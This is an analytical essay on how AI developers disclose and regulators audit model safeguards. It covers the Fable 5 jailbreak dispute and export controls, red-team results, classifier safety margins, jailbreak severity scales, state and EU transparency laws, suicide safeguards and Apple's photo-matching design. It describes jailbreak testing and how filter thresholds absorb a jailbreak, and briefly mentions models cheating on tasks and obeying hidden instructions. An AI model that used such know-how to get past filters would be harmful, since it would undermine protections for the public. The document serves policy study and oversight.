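Anthropic released the model on 9 June in two forms, described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to everyone and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities. If a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber filters, and only vetted defenders of important software could use it.

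Amazon researchers soon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The software developer Simon Willison, who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, recorded on his blog that his access ended at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026).

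On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls the controls the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

### What Anthropic had shown by 12 June

Anthropic had more evidence for these filters than most companies offer at a launch.

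- Government bodies, private firms and the company's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and Anthropic said that none had found a universal jailbreak.
- An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that invited testers attacked Fable 5 itself, while the public attacked similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June.
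- An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyber attacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none.
- In ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. They did so after an average of 27 turns, in runs that could last 300.

The British AI Security Institute tested the final version of the filters and had more success. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task, though the institute could not reliably get Fable 5 to complete a whole task. The institute called these results interim and warned against judging the filters' strength by the time taken. Anthropic deserves credit for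 publishing the results in the system card.

Anthropic summarised the testing less carefully as the dispute began. At launch, it said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", meaning long jobs that the model carries out by itself. Three days later, it dropped that qualification and said that no tester had found one. It also said that nobody had disclosed to it even a narrow jailbreak that was concerning and had led to a harmful result. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's findings, unless Anthropic thought the answers gave too little help to count as harmful.

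None of this evidence could settle an argument about a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out, and it believed that narrow ones existed for every model in the industry. A model could go a thousand hours without a universal jailbreak and still have any number of narrow ones. The government needed to know what this method could get out of the model and whether someone could extend it.

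The design of the tests also limited their use here. Anthropic had built the main set of tasks so that models like Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. If Fable 5 failed one, its safeguards were probably responsible. This was a sensible way to measure a filter, but it could not show whether a jailbreak would release abilities that only the new model had, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

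### The government's case

The government published very little. Anthropic said that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Politico reported that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

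Officials had some reason to want Fable 5 offline while they found out how far Amazon's method could be extended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so the public's protection depended on the safeguards. A demonstration shows only what the researchers tried, and the British testers had extended their own jailbreak considerably in two days.

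However, the order was poorly suited to that danger, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak as a foreign one. It became a general suspension only because Anthropic could not check nationality. The government also gave no public standard for imposing or lifting the order. When it ended, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which leaves unclear whether they still thought the jailbreak was serious.

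Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. CNAS criticised the lack of a process too. It recommended that reports of jailbreaks go to CAISI (the American government's AI testing centre) and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models and grade the danger before anyone chose a response.

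The two sides may not have been discussing the same evidence. In an early version of its statement, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had reviewed "the report". In the later version, it called this "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". CNAS mentions researchers at several companies besides Amazon, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but on 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

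### What Anthropic added on 30 June

Anthropic gave three further pieces of evidence when it announced the model's return.

| Claim | Who measured it | What Anthropic published | Could an outsider repeat it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker models could produce the same results | Anthropic | The names of the models | No, without the vulnerabilities and the prompts |
| A new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases | Anthropic, which worked with the government on the filter | The percentage | No, without the technique and the test cases |
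| The safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | CAISI | One sentence reporting CAISI's view | No, without the tests, the access and the results |

Anthropic says that models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got from another model. Amazon and the government took part in the review and could have objected, which makes Anthropic's claim more credible. But Anthropic doesn't say how many tries each model needed, or whether the testers told the models where to look, which can make a flaw far easier to find. The comparison also covers only what was in the report, and the technique might have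 produced more if someone else had used it.

Anthropic does not say how many cases the 99 per cent figure is based on. The figure applies to "the specific technique" in the report, not to variations of it. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

When the new filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code, so a blocked user may still get the same help unless that model's own safeguards prevent it. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the help was harmless, but it also suggests that the new filter did more to meet the government's objection than to reduce what attackers could obtain.

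CAISI's verdict is the only one of the three from outside the company, but the phrase "extraordinarily strong" appears in Anthropic's summary, which doesn't give the hours spent testing, the number of attempts or the results. CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic used the same words for both. If CAISI's researchers thought the original filters were that strong, their view seems at odds with the decision to suspend the model, which was made by CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department. They may have meant that the filters were strong overall but had one gap. CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter a company that its department had just restricted, although by 30 June the department had an interest in showing that the problem was solved.

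### Four categories and a safety margin

In July Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cyber filters should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
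| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

This is an unusually full disclosure at level 3, the statement of what a filter should block. The system card had already outlined the architecture, a probe followed by a second filter, as in the 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic did not publish the thresholds, the test sets or the share of each category that the filters block. An outsider can therefore check whether the list is sensible, but not whether the filters match it.

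The "large fraction" of low-risk requests is deliberate. Anthropic calls it a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1, and dangerous ones score 0.80 or more. If a company blocks at 0.80, a jailbreak that lowers every score by 0.20 would let through a dangerous request that had scored 0.85. If the company blocks at 0.50 instead, the same jailbreak lowers that request only to 0.65, and the filter still stops it. A request that had scored 0.60 would get through, but it was not dangerous to begin with.

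Anthropic said every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor kind. Its published categories don't entirely support that description of the Amazon report. Finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use, but writing exploits is in the high-risk category, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic would presumably answer that Haiku 4.5 could write it too, but the high-risk category has no exception for easy exploits.

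Someone who reports a jailbreak sees only that a previously blocked request now gets an answer. Without the thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell whether the answer came from the margin or from the dangerous region behind it, and the company can always say it came from the margin. Publishing the categories makes that claim easier to challenge, because a critic can at least point to the relevant line of the list.

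It may also be impossible for a filter to apply one of the boundaries accurately. Anthropic wants to allow the discovery of easy flaws and block the discovery of hard ones, but a request to search code looks much the same in both cases because nobody knows how well hidden the flaws are until somebody finds them. The filter can estimate the difficulty from the kind of software, which naturally leads to a wide margin, or it can evaluate the answer once it has been written.

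### The cost to ordinary users

The filters' safety margin means that they also catch some harmless requests. At launch, Anthropic said that the filters sent requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. At 5 per cent, a programmer who opened 20 sessions a week would be switched to Opus 4.8 about once a week. The figure covers all the filters together and includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate.

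Users complained from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* pointed out that the filter added in June made matters worse. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which it lists as benign activities, but gave no figure for the increase.

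### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it published with the categories. Assessors use the scale to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that other tools already provide | Output that greatly speeds up an expert's work |
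| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many unrelated tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the known method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted finder | A method already public |

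If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0 ("Informational"). Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level up to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it, which prevents a company from arguing a bad rating down afterwards. The draft's reasons for raising the level include a jailbreak that can't be fixed quickly, one that becomes worse when combined with others, and an output so dangerous that it matters even if the method is narrow. The rule doesn't prevent a low score at the first step, where a company's own judgement has the most influence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write from experience that developers listen to outside testers but dispute severity and decide alone when to update their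 safeguards.

Anthropic's draft would have favoured the company in its own dispute. If weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero, and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would be rated CJS-0. That result rests entirely on Anthropic's unpublished comparison with the weaker models. CNAS proposed a rival set of axes for the government to use. One of them, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task, so it would have captured the progress the British testers made in two days.

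### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the draft scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used logging software. In the example, somebody jailbreaks a model at that time and the model finds the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it, so the capability gain is high. If the jailbreak works only on that flaw, it scores zero for breadth, but the assessor can still raise the level because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

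If somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The model has done the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

Measuring danger against existing tools makes sense, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does them little good. But the baseline moves as those tools improve, so each rating needs a date. A company that reports fewer serious jailbreaks each year may have better filters, or it may be measuring against stronger competitors. If each release in a series added a little capability, every jailbreak could also score low against the model before it, even if the total change over two years were large.

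The baseline also depends on how well other companies protect their models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI attacked four leading models with combinations of more than 60 public techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, where a working one cost about $58, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where one cost about $278. If an assessor counts help from a model that anyone can jailbreak for about $58 as "widely available", one company's poor safeguards lower the assessed severity of jailbreaks of every other company's models.

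In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped to found, released version 1.0 of a revised scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The framework has four axes nearly identical to the draft's, each scored from 0 to 3, and it keeps the moving baseline.

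The main change is that capability gain now sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. Anthropic simply added the scores, so a jailbreak that gave attackers only slightly more capability could reach a high total by being broad, easy and public. The ceiling should prevent that. The Forum also stresses that a score of zero means a company should handle the jailbreak through its ordinary procedures, not that the jailbreak is harmless. It invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

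### Later tests of Fable 5 and its successors

FAR.AI's July test is the best independent evidence on Fable 5 after its return. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model it tested, and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The random attacks suit the rule of three better than human attempts, because none of them builds on the last. With no successes in 1,000, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3 per cent for attacks assembled in the same way. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", since it used only techniques that were already public. The test improves on Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with earlier models, because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on rival companies' products. Like the testers before the launch, however, FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, so its results don't show whether the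 Amazon report was serious.

Anthropic kept the wide safety margin in Fable 5.1, released in September, because the new model is more capable at cyber tasks. In the model's system card, Anthropic says the filters cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another of its models. It also says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This does not rule out jailbreaks rated CJS-3, "High", on the company's scale.

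Another version, Fable 5.2, appears in a public tracker that the security firm Gray Swan launched in December. Gray Swan also ran the bug bounty for Fable 5, but says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. The results in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* cover behaviors such as cheating on tasks and obeying hidden instructions, but include no score for the cyber filter.

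## Laws that require publication and allow redaction

By the time Anthropic released Fable 5, companies could no longer freely choose how much to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and lets them redact text for certain reasons. Laws elsewhere divide the information differently among the public, the government and outside auditors.

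### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyber attack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control.

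This definition fits biology filters well but cyber filters badly, because a criminal who used a jailbroken chatbot as an assistant would be supervising it, and the attack might therefore not count.

A large developer must publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework, which describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, applies "mitigations" and uses outsiders to check that they work. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The second is a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, due by the time of release. It must summarise the company's risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the company took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report.

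The company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, it could say that it removed the score at which its biology filter blocks a message, because attackers could use that score. California's list of permitted reasons does not include unfinished analysis, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting its May 2025 safeguards report.

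The company can redact text without prior approval and doesn't have to send the full version to the state. But staff who work on these risks can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, such as a bad test result redacted as a "trade secret", and the company may not use a contract to stop them.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company might break this rule by advertising results from filters without disclosing that it had never deployed them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

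California's duty to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days covers misuse only once a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm. A company could find and fix a universal jailbreak for biological weapons without having to tell the state, so the state's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will contain little information about how often filters fail.

California's law is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's draft severity scale, which doesn't count capabilities that other models already offer when rating a jailbreak. The law excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company can't dismiss a risk because a rival's chatbot would give the same answer.

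### A summary has nothing to redact

A document like OpenAI's system card for Astra, published in September 2026, can satisfy the law. The card covers the required subjects in some detail but leaves out the monitors' thresholds, the test questions and the detailed attack scenarios. OpenAI gives one general reason for the omissions, which is that the information could help attackers.

California's redaction rule probably doesn't require more than that. A company must describe any redactions it makes to documents it publishes under the law, but it only has to publish summaries of its risk assessments. A summary leaves out most of the original without redacting anything, so the company has no redactions to describe. The rule has more effect on frameworks, which companies must publish as whole documents, but a framework describes an approach and would rarely include a filter's threshold or error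 rate.

A company could therefore comply without publishing a false positive rate or the number of jailbreaks found. It must disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it could do so without saying how many hours they worked or what access they had. OpenAI published much more than this minimum, so the Astra card is better evidence of what OpenAI chose to publish than of what the law can make a reluctant company publish.

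### Europe's regulator gets the full report

The European Union's rules give the regulator more information but guarantee less public disclosure. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

Under the Code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their safety frameworks and a report on each model. The report explains how the company assessed the risks, what safeguards it uses and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets these documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The company publishes a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it may leave out anything that would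 weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the Code doesn't require the company to describe what it left out.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. Through the AI Office it can:

- demand documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code;
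- require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office could presumably ask for a filter's thresholds and its record of jailbreaks, since a developer relies on them to show that the risk is acceptable. The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But European citizens would benefit from these powers only indirectly, because they would have to trust that the AI Office had the staff to read the reports critically, and they might never learn what it had objected to.

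### An older duty to publish error rates

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries above a certain size to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. The largest platforms report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by language. Such a breakdown would be useful for chatbot filters, since Llama Guard 4 did much worse in other languages than in English.

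The Act probably doesn't cover most chatbot filters, because it applies to services that transmit, store or search for other people's information, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. It may still cover some features, such as search or a page where users share their chats. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a search engine as very large.

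Even then, the Act defines moderation as action against content that users provide. That might cover an input filter, but it would not easily cover a filter that blocks the chatbot's own answer. The law is a useful precedent for publishing error rates, but it would need new wording to cover the filters that matter most here.

### What an auditor sees

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law resembles California's but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

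The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that compares the two states. Their report must cover any material departures from the law, the company's internal controls, the audit's method and the kind of information they reviewed.

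Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The company keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. The grounds for redaction are much the same as California's. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security.

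An Illinois audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its filters work. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outsiders will attack its biology filter every three months. The auditor can confirm that the attacks took place on schedule, and the company can pass even if every attack broke the filter. If the company had instead promised to withdraw any model with an unrepaired universal jailbreak, the auditor would have to find out whether there was one. The audit's value depends on how specific the company's promises are, and a company that expects an audit has a reason to make them vague.

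California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a company to hire one. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check AI systems' internal controls for compliance with state law. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the subject of the audit.

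Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must list "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor. Readers of the British and American governments' tests of OpenAI's safeguards had no such list. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law has no general requirement to publish it. The public register will include the auditor's standard procedure, from which the auditor may redact trade secrets.

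Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 at the same time, CIO Dive reported. The law sets up a framework for independent assessments, which Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls "first-in-the-nation" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. In the version the Assembly committee analysed in July, a new commission would publish two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The demanding standards would cover whether a system's safeguards are adequate in operation, which the Illinois audit can miss. A company would not be liable merely for failing to meet the demanding standards.

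| Law or code | What the public gets | What the government gets | What an outside reviewer gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | The framework and a summary of each model's risk assessments, with redactions | The public documents, and confidential summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Nothing by right |
| EU Code of Practice | A summary, in some cases | The full framework and model reports | Access to the model, if the AI Office appoints the reviewer |
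| Illinois SB 315 | A summary and redacted copy of the audit report | A redacted copy of the audit report | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor's registration details and procedure | The same details, and complaints about auditors | Whatever access the audit allows, with a duty to report gaps |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires no independent audit. The state first passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. California also dropped an audit requirement. An early draft of its SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. New York's law also doesn't protect whistleblowers, according to Davis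 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it lacks one of the few checks on dishonest redaction.

### Conversations about suicide

Most harm from chatbots falls far below California's threshold of 50 casualties. The state's SB 243 addresses a more common danger, what a companion chatbot tells someone who is thinking about suicide. Operators must have a protocol for these conversations that includes referring the user to a crisis service, and they must publish its details on their websites. From July 2027, they must also report their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits with public summaries, but legislators removed that requirement too.

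A count of referrals is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because it leaves out the conversations in which the chatbot should have made a referral and didn't. An operator that made 10,000 referrals could have caught nearly everyone at risk or missed four people in five.

OpenAI has voluntarily published figures that come closer to measuring this. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-5 model in ChatGPT, made with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, then tested the model on conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds scores from two older tests, which check only that an answer contains nothing forbidden. The last column of the table compares failure rates before and after the update. For the three tests with scores,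 this comparison is calculated from those scores.

| Test for self-harm and suicide | Compared with | Who judged | Result | Fall in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Automated graders | 91% compliant, up from 77% | 61% |
| 630 responses in difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | Clinicians | Rates not given | 52% |
| Messages showing intent | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Language models | 0.933, up from 0.874 | 47% |
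| Requests for instructions | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Language models | 0.890, up from 0.805 | 44% |
| Real conversations | Before the update and other new safeguards | OpenAI's estimate | Rates not given | 65% |

All five comparisons show improvement, which is good evidence that the update helped, but the size of the improvement is less clear. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult tests don't represent ordinary traffic, so the 91 per cent doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9 per cent of real conversations about suicide. The estimate for real conversations, a 65 per cent fall, would matter most to the public, but it comes without a starting rate. The fall could be from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent.

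That difference affects a lot of people. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users each week, or 1,500 in every million, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. If each had one such conversation, a 3.5 per cent rate of poor responses would mean about 52 a week for every million users, and a 0.35 per cent rate would mean about five.

OpenAI also has to find these conversations before it can count the bad answers. It acknowledges that they are hard to detect because they are rare, and that catching a useful share of them means accepting false alarms. If its detector misses people who express distress indirectly, the 65 per cent estimate excludes their conversations, which may be the ones the model handles worst.

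Clinicians often disagreed about what a good answer was, reaching the same verdict on 71 to 77 per cent of responses across the mental health subjects they reviewed. A high score from an automated grader can't be more certain than the human judgement behind it, though this doesn't mean the measured improvement isn't real. OpenAI recruited the clinicians, wrote the guides and kept the conversations private, so outsiders can't repeat any of these tests. It did publish some unfavourable results from the same update, including a slightly lower score on extremist content.

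OpenAI later extended this work with safety summaries, which help the model recognise risks that become clear only over time. Its published evidence again came from internal testing. The company said it might explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety.

Secrecy is harder to justify for these safeguards than for biology filters. Most people in distress aren't trying to defeat the chatbot, and knowing that it will suggest a crisis line doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A company has some reason to keep the exact phrases that trigger an intervention private, because someone looking for dangerous instructions could misuse them. It has much less reason to withhold how often the model failed in real conversations.

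### Who should judge a redaction

Critics of redaction can point out that California and Illinois let the company decide first what to redact, even though it has the most to hide. Trade secrecy is an especially convenient reason to give, because nearly any test result has some commercial value. Customers may not push for more disclosure, either. Hall and colleagues argue that when people can't understand a technology or realistically avoid it, society may need ways to establish public trust even if there is little market demand for them.

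Requiring companies to publish more detail also carries risks. If a law required them to publish thresholds or working jailbreaks, attackers could read them, and amending the law later wouldn't make them secret again. Giving the full reports to a regulator instead would create a target for thieves, as a jailbreak clearinghouse would. And since California requires summaries of the assessments a company has made, a company that tests less has less bad news to publish. Stricter publication rules could increase the incentive to test less unless they also set a minimum amount of testing.

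Audits avoid some of these problems but need competent auditors. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have professional standards and a duty to protect trade secrets. As industry lobbyists, these groups have an interest in delay, but the shortage of auditors is real, and the Illinois requirement begins a year before California's register has to open.

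Anthropic has proposed a rule that would make redaction easier to trust. Developers would give an independent evaluator the unredacted risk report, and the evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the missing text mattered. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the company freely. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports already work roughly this way. A discussion draft of a federal law, released in June 2026, would also give licensed auditors unredacted material twice a year. Neither Illinois law nor California's AB 1405 requires audit reports to include an opinion on the redactions.

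## Proving a result about a hidden filter: Apple's image matching and cryptographic audits

An auditor who reads a company's full records can vouch for what they contain, but the public still has to trust the auditor. Cryptographers have developed methods that reduce the need for this trust by letting anyone check a claim about a secret system without seeing inside it. Apple planned to use some of these methods on a very large scale in 2021, when it proposed to check photos that iPhone owners stored in iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse.

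### Matching photos against a secret list

Apple (2021) described the plan in a threat model. Child-safety organisations would supply fingerprints of known abuse images, and each phone would check its owner's photos against them before upload. NeuralHash, a perceptual hashing program, produced the fingerprints by reducing each image to a short string of bits, so that a resized or compressed copy would get the same string.

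The phone would put each photo's match result, which it could not read, in an encrypted "safety voucher" with a reduced version of the photo, and upload the voucher to Apple. Apple's servers could read the vouchers for matching photos only once an account had about 30 matches. The phone would split a decryption key into shares and put one in each voucher, where the server could reach it only if the photo matched. Thirty shares would be enough to rebuild the key, but 29 would reveal nothing about it, just as it takes two points to fix a straight line. Once an account reached the threshold, Apple would check the images with a second kind of fingerprint, and its staff would look at them before closing the account and reporting the owner.

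Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. In its test, 100 million innocent photos produced three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, which it called a margin of two orders of magnitude, although one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate. The exact margin hardly matters. If a library has *N* photos and each has a chance *p* of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = *Np*. If the errors are independent and λ is small, the chance of at least 30 is roughly

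λ³⁰ · e^(−λ) / 30!

A library of a million photos has λ = 1, which gives a chance of about 10⁻³³. A library of 5.7 million photos would still meet Apple's target.

The weak point is the assumption that false matches occur independently. Someone with hundreds of nearly identical photos could get many false matches at once, and an attacker could create them on purpose. Outsiders also could not repeat the test without the list of fingerprints. Roboflow, a company that makes image-recognition tools, could not find out how long the list was.

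Apple scrambled the phone's copy of the list so that neither users nor researchers who took the phone apart could learn which images were on it. The matching software was open to inspection, and the secrecy of users' photos depended on keys, so the design largely followed Kerckhoffs's principle.

Apple also published assessments by outside academics. In *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, the cryptographer Benny Pinkas (2021) wrote that he had checked and confirmed the security proofs. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, David Forsyth (2021) assessed the image matching used to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), relying partly on experimental results that Apple had shown him privately. He approved of giving users no sign of a match, which made the system more like Swire's hidden camera than a chatbot filter that visibly blocks requests. He described the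 rate of missed images only as "moderate". The public therefore learned much more about false alarms than about misses, the reverse of what it learned from Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025.

### A number in the Settings menu

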